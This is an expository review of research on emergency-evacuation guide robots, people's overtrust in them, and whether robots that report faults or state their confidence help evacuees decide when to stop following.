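# Robots that signal their own malfunction or uncertainty, and whether this curbs overtrust in emergencies

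## Guide robots, overtrust and the kinds of signal a robot can give

A guide robot is a mobile robot that leads or points people to an exit during an evacuation. Much of the research testing such robots with human participants comes from Paul Robinette, Alan Wagner and Ayanna Howard, engineers who began working together on it at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Robinette, Li and colleagues reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) that, in a staged fire with artificial smoke, most participants followed a robot that had visibly failed minutes earlier. One proposed remedy for this overtrust is a robot that reports its own faults, shows how sure it is of its directions or gives its reasons, so that people stop following it when it is wrong. Researchers disagree about whether such signals would work, and some would prefer that the robot stop guiding altogether.

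### What the robot does and what the evacuee decides

The case for guide robots begins with the limits of existing evacuation aids. Exit signs, floor lighting and announcements show a route reasonably well, as Wagner grants in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), but they cannot react to the emergency, and whoever makes the announcements may know little about it. During the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, people heard instructions over the public address system to return to their desks. People also hesitate to leave. After the 1993 bombing of the same complex, some were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation. A robot at the scene could steer evacuees away from a blocked exit and urge stragglers individually to leave.

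The simplest design works like a traffic policeman. When the alarm sounds, the robot drives to a fixed point nearby, such as a corridor, and directs people from there. It may broadcast a message but be unable to answer questions. Several of these robots can stand at junctions, each directing evacuees to the next until they reach an exit. A shepherding robot travels with the evacuees all the way and matches their pace, which makes it much harder to build. In 2021 Wagner knew of none outside simulation.

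A guide robot's design limits what it can tell people and when. A shepherding robot stays close enough to announce a fault at any moment, but a pointing robot that detects its error late cannot reach a person who has already turned the corner. Wagner warns that evacuees between two robots may become confused if one robot sends them back the way they came.

A robot can fail at this job without any sinister cause. It will usually carry a map of the building and its exits, and if the owners have since closed a hallway, the robot could in the worst case lead people to an exit that no longer exists. The robot's purpose does not matter to the person behind it. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2013), in *Building and Maintaining Trust Between Humans and Guidance Robots in an Emergency*, treat a robot that gets lost on the way to a safe exit as one that has failed to guide safely. They set out the evacuee's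 decision as a small game, with idealised scores in which a negative number is a cost to the evacuee:

| | Robot guides safely | Robot does not guide safely |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuee follows | 0 | −20 |
| Evacuee ignores the robot | −5 | −5 |

The −5 is the score for searching for an exit alone, and the −20 is the score for remaining in the disaster area behind a lost robot. On these scores, following the robot is the better choice as long as the chance of bad guidance is below one in four, since a quarter of 20 is 5. A fault signal is useful if it raises the evacuee's estimate of that chance above one in four when the robot is in fact wrong. Staying with a robot that was wrong is the worse mistake, since it loses 15 points more than leaving would have, while leaving a robot that was right loses 5.

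These numbers are only illustrative, and the −5 hides most of the differences between evacuees. Someone who ignores the robot might follow other people, head for a familiar exit, or read a marked exit sign. Robinette and colleagues note that evacuees tend to prefer the main entrance, sometimes to the point of trampling at the door, and some will not leave until they have found their family. Someone who can see the door she came in by loses little by ignoring the robot. If her search scores −1 instead of −5, the break-even chance of bad guidance drops to one in twenty. A hotel guest in thick smoke has far more reason to stay with a guide that might be wrong. The words "I may be wrong" should affect these two people differently, and the guest needs to be told where else to go.

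Evacuees also have less power than most people who deal with robots. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) point out in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that evacuees, unlike operators, cannot take back control of a machine that is performing badly, and must weigh their own intuition against the robot's instructions while in physical danger.

### Trust, overtrust and calibration

Wagner and colleagues define trust as a belief that another party will act to reduce a risk one has taken on. Their standard example is the trust fall, in which one player leans back and relies on another to catch her. Under this definition, the other party's conduct must affect the outcome if one takes the risk and make no real difference if one declines it. Kept trust must also be worth more than not trusting, which must be worth more than broken trust. The evacuation game meets these conditions, with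 payoffs of 0 for kept trust, −5 for not trusting and −20 for broken trust. The person must also think it sufficiently likely that the other party will keep that trust, and in their fuller treatment Wagner and colleagues combine this likelihood with the size of the loss in a formula for risk.

They add that a choice counts as trust only if the person recognises an alternative. Someone who misses the exit sign and follows the robot because they see no other guidance is not trusting it in this sense. A warning about the robot's reliability would do little for that person unless it also showed the other way out.

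Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an older definition that comes from the study of autopilots, paper mills and other automated systems. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) lists this definition among the prevalent ones, but reports that researchers in human-robot interaction still don't agree on one.

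Both definitions require that the person stand to lose something and depend on another party, but they differ on what trust is. Lee and See treat it as an attitude, within a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Wagner and colleagues treat trust as a belief, a form of knowledge that a person uses to estimate how the other party will act. On their account, a credible "I am lost" should change the evacuee's decision fairly directly. On Lee and See's account, the message must still change the person's attitude, intention and behaviour in turn, and lack of time or effort can prevent the last step. A person could accept the message, trust the robot less and still follow it.

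Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and it leads to misuse. Trust that falls short of them leads to disuse, in which people reject a system that would have helped them. Lee and See call this distrust, though more recent papers often call it undertrust. In an evacuation, the harm depends on where people walk, so it makes sense to define these terms by reliance. Overtrust then means relying on a robot more than its ability in the situation warrants, and undertrust means relying on it less. Trust calibration means adjusting a person's reliance, upward or downward, to match how reliable the robot is.

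Early work on guide robots mostly aimed to increase trust. The 2013 paper by Robinette and colleagues describes four types of evacuee who resist the robot, including parents searching for a child and people convinced that they know a better route, and suggests ways to win them over. It also describes one type who trust the robot too much, but the response it proposes for them, an honest explanation of why the robot has slowed down, is meant to increase trust. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026), by contrast, argues for calibrating trust in technology in general rather than only trying to raise it.

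Overtrust is defined relative to the situation, so a person's average level of trust reveals little about it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes calibration as whether people's judgements and reliance track a system's capability under the conditions they actually meet. Suppose a robot guides correctly on nineteen days out of twenty. A person who is 95 per cent sure of it every day is right on average but relies on it too much on the day it fails. Lee and See would say that this person's trust has poor resolution, meaning that large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust. They distinguish resolution from specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function of the system. A robot that lost its way to a meeting room may or may not have a sound map of the fire exits, and an evacuee has to guess unless someone tells him which function has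 failed.

Following a robot means taking the route it indicates, which is different from saying that one trusts it. Wagner reports that recorded movements often conflict with people's own accounts of what they did, and Wagner and colleagues suspect that some participants infer afterwards that they must have trusted the robot because they followed it. Behaviour is not a clean measure of trust either, because people may follow a robot without believing it if they see no other way out. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers treat trust calibration and appropriate reliance as separate ideas but measure them in largely the same way, typically by changing how trustworthy a system is and recording how far people rely on it.

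The most direct measure for a signalling robot is the heed rate, the share of people who stop following the robot after it signals a fault or doubt. It needs a comparison group that receives no signal, because some evacuees stop following without any prompt. It also needs to be compared with the share who stop following after a false alarm, which is a fault signal given when the robot's guidance is right. If people abandoned the robot at every signal, the heed rate would be 100%, but every false alarm would produce undertrust.

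### Four kinds of signal

A fault signal is any message, display or movement by which a robot shows that it has failed or is failing. A wrong turn on its own is only a failure, which the person has to notice and interpret unaided. Designers can give a robot four kinds of signal about its guidance, and each requires something different from the person.

A robot can report a fault that affects the guidance it is currently giving, for example by saying, "My navigation has failed. Do not follow me. Use the exit behind you." This leaves the evacuee little to infer, but the robot must first detect the fault. A robot with an out-of-date map may not detect the error, and will then direct people to a closed exit without warning.

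A robot can admit a past error, for example by saying "I took a wrong turn on the way to the meeting room." This leaves open whether the robot is still unreliable. Such an admission can also be used to increase trust rather than curb it, since designers have studied ways for a robot to repair trust after a mistake, and a listener may take the admission as a sign that the trouble is over.

A confidence display is a statement or visual cue that gives the robot's estimate of how likely its guidance is to be right, such as "I am 70 per cent sure that this corridor leads to an open exit" or a light that turns from green to amber. The evacuee must then decide whether to follow the robot. On Robinette and colleagues' scores, a 30 per cent chance of bad guidance is enough to make leaving the robot the better choice, but a frightened person may well hear "70 per cent sure" as encouragement. Expressing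 doubt also fits poorly with Wagner's design principles, which call for an evacuation robot to act as an authority figure, with beacon lights and forceful gestures.

An explanation is a reason the robot gives for its guidance or for asking people to follow it. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues wrote several for a simulated robot in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020), including "Excuse me, would you like to follow me because I know the closest exit?" Another version gave the reason "because I am a robot". This is a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but adds no relevant information. The term comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer's work on everyday requests. A robot can also give an explanation with a fault report, but guide-robot researchers usually use explanations to persuade people to follow the robot.

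The source of the signal matters as much as its content. The signal can come from the robot or from a bystander, such as an experimenter, a member of staff or a firefighter. A bystander can know about faults that the robot cannot detect, and can contradict the robot while it is still pointing. Timing matters too. If the signal comes before the emergency, the person has to remember it and decide that it still applies once the alarm sounds. If it comes during the emergency, it competes with sirens, smoke and other people for the person's attention. Wagner describes people in that situation as tense, confused and inclined to react to the robot without considering its performance. He therefore wants the robot's messages short, which leaves little room to explain carefully what has gone wrong.

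Some studies of these signals use a physical robot and a staged emergency, some use a virtual building on a screen, and others involve no emergency at all. Wagner argues that researchers cannot assume that laboratory results will hold in a real emergency. In 2021, he could name only one test of a physical guide robot with human evacuees apart from his own group's.

Three views of what to do about overtrust follow from this. The first is that the robot should warn people, because they will use the information to decide when to stop following it. Wagner counts explanations that prevent overtrust among the technology worth developing. The second is that designers should not rely on warnings, because speech itself encourages people to follow the robot, a danger that Nayyar and colleagues raise about explanations. The third is that the robot should stop guiding people and keep out of their way.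 Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026) favour this approach in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, citing overtrust, legal liability and ethical concerns.

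## What people did when they had seen or been told that the robot was faulty

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette's team staged a fire during what seemed to be an errand. The team asked 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's press release for the study, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). For the main study, the team recruited participants at Georgia Tech, paid them $10 each and did not tell them to expect an emergency, according to Wagner's lecture slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. An ethics board had approved the plan.

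### The errand and the fire

A hidden researcher steered the robot, a method called "Wizard of Oz" because the machine only appears to act by itself. Each participant made the trip alone, so nobody could copy other evacuees. In the conference room, the participant closed the door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. A buzzer sounded along with the words "Evacuate! Smoke! Evacuate!", according to R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016).

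When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. Only the robot pointed to this exit. Participants had to choose between it and the doorway they had entered through minutes earlier, which was in another direction and marked by exit signs.

The robot's pointing was a strong cue because the team had worked on making its directions clear. Wagner describes earlier tests, with 368 participants in all, of how well different robot designs could give directions on a screen, by remote video and in person. People did not understand the instructions from a robot's movement alone, but several arms made them easy to understand. The designs also had to be able to tell people whether to approach, but in the staged fire the robot used its arms to direct people onward.

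### Twenty-six people and a detour

The main study had 26 participants. The robot led 13 of them to the conference room efficiently. It led the other 13 into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before reaching the right one. All 26 followed the robot in the fire.

Wagner and colleagues had expected the second group to leave the robot. Their formula for risk implied that a robot that had just lost its way would look too risky to follow, and participants in their earlier virtual versions of the task had often abandoned such a robot. The physical experiment showed no sign of the predicted difference, but a group of thirteen is too small to rule out a modest one. Even if one person in five would leave a robot that had driven in circles, all thirteen would still follow it about one time in eighteen.

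Following a robot after one bad trip is not necessarily a mistake. In the evacuation game described earlier, following is the better choice as long as the chance of bad guidance is below one in four. Suppose a participant trusts robots as much as if she had watched one make twenty trips and fail once. One more failure raises her estimate from 1 in 20 to 2 in 21, or just under 10 per cent, so she should still follow. But if she knows that a familiar door is close by, the threshold falls to one in twenty, and the same bad trip should send her to the door. The participants did have a familiar door, but Wagner reports that few of them noticed the exit sign. Someone who overlooks the door will accept too high a chance of bad guidance.

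There is also some doubt about whether to call this overtrust, because the back exit was a real exit and the robot's guidance in the main study did not strand anyone. Half the participants had seen the robot get its only previous trip wrong, so they had reason to be wary, but its guidance in the emergency gave them no reason to stop following it. The team needed another condition to find out what people would do when the robot was wrong during the emergency itself.

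### Broken, immobilised and pointing at a dark room

After the main study, the team ran three small exploratory conditions, each with a different kind of failure. Wagner lists them as Broken Robot, Immobilized Robot (five people) and Incorrect Guidance (six people). Since 42 people took part in all, including the main study, Broken Robot must have had five.

According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room for several participants, and an experimenter told them that it had broken down. This matches at least the Broken Robot condition. At no other point in the experiment did anyone tell a participant in words that the robot was faulty.

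In the Incorrect Guidance condition, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking part of the doorway. The technology site Gizmodo reported that two people squeezed past a couch and went in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers came to fetch them, and the other two turned round and left by the marked exit. According to the paper's abstract, most people in this condition did not take the safe way out, which was the way they had come in.

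Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. This count agrees with the results above. Subtracting the 26 people in the main study and the six in the dark-room condition leaves ten in the Broken Robot and Immobilized Robot conditions, of whom nine followed the robot and one left by the marked exit.

| Condition | People | Followed | Waited by the robot | Left by the marked exit |
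|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trip | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Circuitous trip | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken Robot and Immobilized Robot together | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Incorrect Guidance (dark room) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

Published accounts do not all match this table. Wagner and colleagues wrote in 2018 that 27 of the 29 people with a faulty robot (93 per cent) followed it or stood by it, while Robinette's count implies 26 (90 per cent). That difference is minor, but the claim that everyone followed the robot is more misleading. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor, for *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, that his team had not expected 100 per cent of people to trust the robot as a guide, and the press release quotes him as saying that all of the volunteers followed it. This is true of the 26 people in the main study, but five of the 42 did not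 follow it, four of them in the dark-room condition.

That was the only condition in which participants could see the robot make an obvious mistake while they were deciding what to do. Georgia Tech Research Institute says that participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Two of six left, compared with one of the ten in the other exploratory conditions and none of the 26. This would be expected if a failure matters more when people see it happen, but the groups are so small that one different decision would nearly erase the gap between the last two conditions.

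The two people who waited are hard to classify as having heeded or ignored a warning. They didn't take the robot's route, but in a fire they would have stayed in danger. In the evacuation game, standing still beside a lost robot would be about as bad for them as following it. Wagner and colleagues counted these two as followers in their 93 per cent, while Robinette counted them separately. The separate count is more useful for judging a fault signal, because a signal that makes people wait instead of following the robot reduces following without getting anyone out.

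### A fault announced by a bystander

The robot never signaled a fault to any participant. The only warning came from the experimenter, before the fire, when the robot's task was to guide the participant to a conference room. When the participant later opened the door and found smoke, the robot was lit up and pointing, and showed no sign of having broken down. The study therefore tests how people respond in a staged physical emergency to a fault that the experimenter announced earlier, not to one that the robot reports at the moment of choice.

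An announcement that the robot has broken down may be out of date by the time the listener sees the robot again, because somebody may have repaired it. A participant who had watched it stall and then found it working had some evidence of a repair, particularly as the people who declared it broken were also running the session. A robot that reports its own fault while guiding gives people much less reason to think it has been repaired, since the message is about the guidance it is giving now.

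A person's warning and a robot's own warning also differ in what the robot does next. After the experimenter's remark, the robot still pointed to an exit, so the participant had an earlier statement from a person but also a bright, moving instruction. A robot that detects its own failure can lower its arms as it speaks, so that its words and gestures agree. A bystander can make the warning and the robot agree only by switching the robot off or standing next to it. However, a bystander can recognise a fault that the robot's sensors miss. In the dark room, for example, anyone could see the furniture in the doorway.

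A third difference is what the fault covers. An experimenter who calls a robot broken after it stalls in a corridor has not said whether it can find the fire exits. A participant could accept that the robot drives badly and still believe that it can find the exits. Lee and See call this attachment of trust to one function of a system specificity. An instruction not to follow the robot in a fire would have removed this ambiguity, but the published descriptions of the experiment do not mention one.

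The announcement was arguably a false alarm about the back exit. When the robot pointed to the back of the building, it was pointing to a usable exit, whatever had happened on the way to the conference room. A person who heeded the experimenter and left by the marked door instead would have lost little. The experiment therefore shows that people did not act on a general warning, but not whether they would have been better off if they had.

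Nine of the ten people in the Broken Robot and Immobilized Robot conditions followed the robot, so at least four of the five in the Broken Robot condition did. Five people are too few to show clearly that the warning failed. If half of all people would leave a robot after hearing that it was broken, a group of five would still include at most one leaver nearly one time in five (6 cases in 32). Also, no group watched the robot stall without hearing the experimenter's remark, so the effect of the remark cannot be separated from the effect of the stall.

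Two studies outside emergencies also found that people complied with robots they had reason to doubt, though neither tested a robot's own warning. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Salem and others in which people carried out a robot's odd requests even after it had made errors. They also describe a test by Booth and others in which a robot outside a locked student dormitory asked to be let in. Groups admitted the undisguised robot about 70 per cent of the time, and individuals admitted it about 80 per cent of the time when it posed as a food delivery robot. Of the fifteen people who identified it as a possible bomb threat, thirteen let it in anyway. Wagner adds that the students had recently received security warnings. Here too, people had heard an earlier, general warning from other people before a robot made a specific request in person.

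### What participants said afterwards

Most participants in the staged fire said they had noticed the robot make a mistake earlier, but people still followed it. Wagner and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that participants had missed the detour.

When the researchers asked participants whether they trusted the robot, 81 per cent indicated that following it meant they did. The team suspects that people inferred their trust from having followed the robot, so this answer is a poor guide to what they believed in the smoke. Many had not noticed the exit sign and had concentrated almost entirely on the robot, so by Wagner and colleagues' own definition they did not trust it.

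Several participants explained the risk away as part of the experiment, while others said that they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Scores on a realism scale were low, although Wagner reports a noticeable change on a scale of confusion. People followed the robot whether or not they found the fire realistic, so it is harder to dismiss them as playing along. This does not settle the matter, since someone who half believes in a fire may still find it easier to go where the robot points than to think.

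All six people in the dark-room condition said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again, according to Gizmodo, including the two who had gone into the room and the two who had waited beside the robot. Their loss of trust came too late to help them in the emergency. It does suggest that people will lower their opinion of a guide robot when its failure concerns the exit itself, unlike a wrong turn on the way to a meeting.

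### Rival explanations and the reach of the result

The result has several competing explanations. Participants may have assumed that the robot knew of a better exit, perhaps because the fire was near the door they had used. Under time pressure, they may instead have treated it as an authority figure, or they may have become passive and fixed on the most obvious route, as people in emergencies often do. *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018) raises a more general version of the first explanation, that people might credit a robot with knowledge.

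These explanations predict different responses to a fault signal. If participants thought the robot had better information, a message that its information was wrong should change what they do. If they were fixed on a single route, a message might have little effect while the robot kept pointing, and one that showed them the marked door might have more. The experiment did not compare such messages. The dormitory study weakens the claim that stress alone explains the obedience, since nobody there faced a fire, though people may have different reasons for holding a door for a robot than for following one through smoke.

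The study provides little evidence about evacuees in general, because most of the volunteers were students, the team recruited at an engineering university, and the setting was a single building. Older people, families searching for one another, or hotel guests who have never seen the exits might behave differently. Students at Georgia Tech may also trust a campus robot more than other people would, or have more experience of robots that fail. The participants were also alone, whereas in a real fire some would have followed a crowd or a colleague.

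The exploratory conditions are also weaker evidence. The team added them after the main study to look at different failure modes, so their participants were not part of the comparison between the efficient and circuitous trips. Each condition has about five or six people, which is enough to show that someone will, for example, squeeze past furniture into a dark room because a robot points there, but too few to estimate well how often this would happen.

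Nobody faced real danger, because ethical rules forbid it, and a larger test of the same kind would be hard to run. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same line of research, calls an in-person evacuation experiment "a daunting task", acknowledges that many factors remain unexplored, and turns to virtual reality instead. That would allow larger groups and more kinds of signal, but Wagner has himself cautioned that virtual tests may not capture the visceral side of situations that call for trust.

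## The case for robots that report their faults and their confidence

Designers of guide robots can try to build a robot that never gives wrong directions, or one that makes clear when people should stop relying on it. Perfect guidance is out of reach, partly because developers have little control over the surroundings in which social robots work, as the research agenda *Overtrusting robots* points out. Designers also cannot count on people to act on the failures they see. In the staged fire in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, thirteen people followed a robot that had just led them in circles. Supporters of fault signals conclude that the robot itself should tell people when it is wrong.

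### The argument for disclosure

The argument for reporting faults is that the robot sometimes has information about its own condition that an evacuee usually lacks, and an evacuee who learned of a fault would change course.

The participants in the staged fire held mistaken beliefs about the robot. In 2018 Wagner, Howard and Jason Borenstein reported that most explained their choice to follow the robot by saying they felt it knew more than they did, or that nobody would or could program it to lead people astray. The experimenter's warning corrected neither belief, since the experimenter only apologised, said "The robot is broken again" and gave directions to the meeting room. A robot could have corrected the first belief by reporting that its map was out of date.

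Whether a robot has a confidence level to report depends on how it makes decisions. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes robots that plan with a partially observable Markov decision problem, a mathematical model for acting without full knowledge. Such a robot cannot directly observe whether a building hides gunmen or, in a fire, whether a corridor is clear. It keeps a probability for each possibility, updates the probabilities after every sensor reading and takes the action with the best expected result. It can then state its confidence by putting one of those probabilities into words.

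Suppose a guide robot's map makes it 95 per cent sure that a corridor is clear. Its camera reports an obstruction in 80 per cent of blocked corridors and, by mistake, in 10 per cent of clear ones. In 1,000 such emergencies, the camera would raise 95 false alarms in the 950 clear corridors and detect 40 of the 50 blocked ones. Only 40 of its 135 reports would be correct, so after receiving one the robot should be only about 70 per cent sure that the corridor is clear. Its confidence has fallen because its map and camera disagree, though it has diagnosed no fault in itself.

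In the evacuation game, leaving the robot is the better choice once the chance of bad guidance passes one in four, and about 30 per cent of the reports (40 in 135) are right. An evacuee who left at every such report would gain 15 points on each of the 40 occasions when the corridor was blocked and lose 5 on each of the 95 when it was clear, for a small net gain of 125 points per 1,000 emergencies. If the camera mistook 15 per cent of clear corridors for blocked ones, fewer than one report in four would be right, and evacuees would do better to ignore them all. The reports are more useful to an evacuee who can see the door she came in by. If her own search loses her 1 point instead of 5, her net gain rises to 665.

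On these assumptions, people who ignore a report are no worse off than they would be with a silent robot. The case for fault signals therefore looks strong, but it holds only if the robot's words do not themselves encourage people to follow the robot, a danger Nayyar and colleagues raise.

Wagner, Borenstein and Howard add an ethical argument. They say people overtrust a robot when they underestimate the chance that it will fail, the loss if it does, or both. Overtrust can lead people to tolerate risks they would not normally accept. Someone who does not know about a fault cannot have agreed to the risk it brings, so designers have a reason to disclose it. The three consider transparency about how robots function critical and want people to be able to learn how a robot may fail. One of their examples is a self-driving car that alerts the driver that it is increasingly uncertain about an upcoming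 left turn and suggests switching off the autopilot.

Evacuees arguably have a stronger claim to this information than drivers, because they did not choose the robot. Informing them is also harder, since a driver can learn a car's weaknesses over months, while a hotel guest may first meet the guide robot in a smoky corridor. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard also advise designers, at least in some cases, to avoid features that encourage people to see a robot as human, because this creates a false sense of familiarity. Their advice supports using a plain fault report instead of a message like "I'm sorry, I seem to be lost".

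A robot should arguably disclose a known fault even if hardly anyone acted on the report. But a designer who wants to get people out of a building needs evidence that they would act on it.

### Confidence statements from a simulated scout robot

Wang and her co-authors offer some of the clearest evidence, though it comes from a military computer game with no evacuation. They analysed data from 140 of the people they recruited online. Each participant searched a town of eight buildings three times with a simulated scout robot. The robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then chose whether to wear protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and sent the team back to the start.

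Half the robots were always right, and the other half had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so they occasionally called a dangerous building safe. Some robots gave only their decision. Others added a confidence statement, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", and a third set listed what each sensor had detected. The figures below are for the 68 people who worked with the faulty robots.

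| Faulty robot | Decision only | Decision and confidence | Decision and sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

Both kinds of added information increased trust, correct decisions and completed missions. The differences in how often people followed the robot were not statistically significant. A warning should make people follow a faulty robot less, but this result does not necessarily mean the warnings failed, because the average combines two opposite changes.

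Wang and colleagues do not report how often people rightly ignored the robot, but their other figures, including its error rate of 16.7 per cent, allow an estimate. If a decision counts as correct when it matches the actual danger, people whose robot gave only its decision rejected a little over 40 per cent of its wrong recommendations and followed about 78 per cent of its right ones. People who also heard its confidence rejected about 72 per cent of the wrong ones and followed about 96 per cent of the right ones. The estimate is rough because teams that failed had to search buildings again and so may have faced a different error rate. It suggests that hearing the robot's confidence improved what Lee and See call resolution, since people followed the robot more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

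The confidence figure could do this because it fell when the faulty camera's readings conflicted with those of the microphone or the chemical sensor, as they sometimes did. A guide robot that relies only on an old map has no second source that could reveal an error.

Trust in the faulty robot also rose almost to the 6.18 scored by the perfect robot that stated its confidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem problematic, but suggest that people may have trusted the faulty robot more because its extra information made it more useful. That defence is reasonable, but it depends on the robot giving warnings when people need them. A robot that fails to detect its own error gives no warning, and people who have come to rely on its warnings may take its silence as proof that the route is safe.

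People may also be less likely to follow a correct robot when it states its confidence. They followed the perfect robot 93.4 per cent of the time when it gave only its decision and 87.8 per cent of the time when it added its confidence. The groups had 30 and 23 people and the difference was not significant, so it may be chance. But a drop is what one would expect if some people take "78 per cent" as a reason to hold back.

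### The same robot with military students

*Is It My Looks?*, a follow-up by Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, gives a better test because each participant worked both with robots that stated their confidence and with robots that did not. The participants were 61 students at an American military college. Each completed eight missions, covering fifteen buildings in ten minutes per mission, with a robot that assessed 80 per cent of the buildings correctly. Before each mission, the researchers told participants they were meeting a new robot. The robot again appeared only on a screen.

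Without confidence statements, participants followed 89.3 per cent of the robot's recommendations and made the correct decision 69 per cent of the time. When the robot stated its confidence, they followed 78.9 per cent and made the correct decision 85.1 per cent of the time. This brought reliance close to the robot's actual accuracy of 80 per cent, but that match is weak evidence of calibration by itself, because someone who followed four in five recommendations at random would match it too.

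The rise in correct decisions is stronger evidence. By the same arithmetic as before, participants who heard only the robot's decision must have followed practically all of its wrong recommendations. When it stated its confidence, participants rejected about two-thirds of the wrong ones and followed about 90 per cent of the right ones. They had little other information about which recommendations to doubt.

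Trust ratings rose from 2.99 to 5.07 on a scale of 1 to 7 when the robot stated its confidence, even though people followed it less. A researcher using only a questionnaire would have concluded that the statements increased reliance. An evacuation study would need to record where people walk, because an honest guide robot could get higher trust ratings even if fewer people followed it when it was wrong.

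In the same experiment, some robots admitted after each mistake that their assessment had been wrong and promised to update their algorithms after the mission. This had no significant effect on trust, how often people followed the robot or how often they decided correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because participants never saw the promised improvement. The result also fits the argument for disclosure, because an admission about the last building contains no information about the next one. A guide robot that admits it took a wrong turn on the way to the meeting room has the same shortcoming.

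Confidence statements did not help people understand what was wrong with the robot. When asked which of its components needed repair, participants scored 0.275 out of 1 after hearing the statements and 0.414 without them. Wang and colleagues think people may have relied on the stated confidence instead of working out where the recommendation came from. This matters little to someone who only has to choose a corridor, but it matters to a building manager deciding whether to keep the robot in service.

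### Displaying doubt while driving

An evacuee following a robot needs to know about a change in its reliability when it happens, and researchers studying remotely operated robots were working on that problem before Wang's experiments. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people operate a robot whose reliability dropped at different points in a run. Operators could switch between modes that gave the robot more or less autonomy. The drops affected their trust and when and how often they switched modes. In a regression analysis, participants' trust was tied more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance.

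Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, added feedback about the robot's confidence and measured trust during the run. A questionnaire at the end can hide how trust changed, since people may remember the first or last part best. According to Wang and colleagues, the experiment found that early drops in reliability lowered trust much more than later ones. If this carries over to evacuations, disclosing a fault would help most before the robot starts leading anyone, but robots often do not discover a blocked corridor until they are halfway down it.

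Operators' trust does not always follow a robot's performance, even when they can see that performance change. In *Robot confidence and trust alignment*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2013) argue that trust should ideally follow performance from moment to moment, and that designers need ways to detect and alter misplaced trust. One such method is an adaptive cue, which the robot gives only when it detects that a person is relying on it too much. Adaptive cues should annoy people less than a constant display, and people may be less likely to tune them out.

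For a guide robot, though, an adaptive cue comes close to an ordinary fault signal. To identify overtrust, the robot must detect both that the person is relying on it and that it is unreliable. It can check fairly easily whether someone is behind it, but detecting that its own guidance is wrong is hard. Once it has detected that, it has no reason to delay the warning. Watching the evacuee could still help after the first warning, because the robot could repeat it more forcefully to someone who kept following. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard make a related proposal, that robots entrusted with people's safety may need to recognise whether a person is paying attention.

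Robots can also show doubt through movement. *Expressing a robot's confidence with motion-based artificial subtle expressions* (2013) proposed a robot that hesitates by turning slowly towards the person before giving low-confidence advice. This is inexpensive and needs no shared language, but hesitation delays guidance in a fire, and a stalled robot may look much the same.

### Methods for dampening trust

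In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2019) propose a theory of how robots might manage trust over months or years of teamwork. They separate trust repair, which raises trust that has fallen too low, from trust dampening, which lowers trust that is too high. A robot would dampen trust after succeeding by luck or making a mistake that nobody noticed. They think dampening may be especially necessary early on, because people tend to expect too much of a machine when they first meet it.

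In the staged fire, this would apply most clearly to the thirteen people whose trip to the meeting room went smoothly, since they had seen no mistake. De Visser and colleagues list six methods of dampening, and a guide robot could use them in ways like these:

| Method | A possible use by a guide robot |
|---|---|
| Lowering expectations | Warn visitors on arrival that it may guide badly in smoke |
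| Expressing reduced confidence | "I am not sure that this corridor is open" |
| Giving caveats | State that it cannot tell whether an exit is locked |
| Conveying its limitations | Explain that its map covers only the ground floor |
| Requesting assistance | Ask a member of staff to check the route |
| Giving timely warnings | Report a fault while the evacuee can still turn back |

Only some of these suit an emergency. A request for assistance works only if someone is there to answer it. De Visser and colleagues say that a timely warning should let teammates adapt and take over part of the task. In an evacuation, this means that the evacuee must find the way out, so the warning also needs to name another exit.

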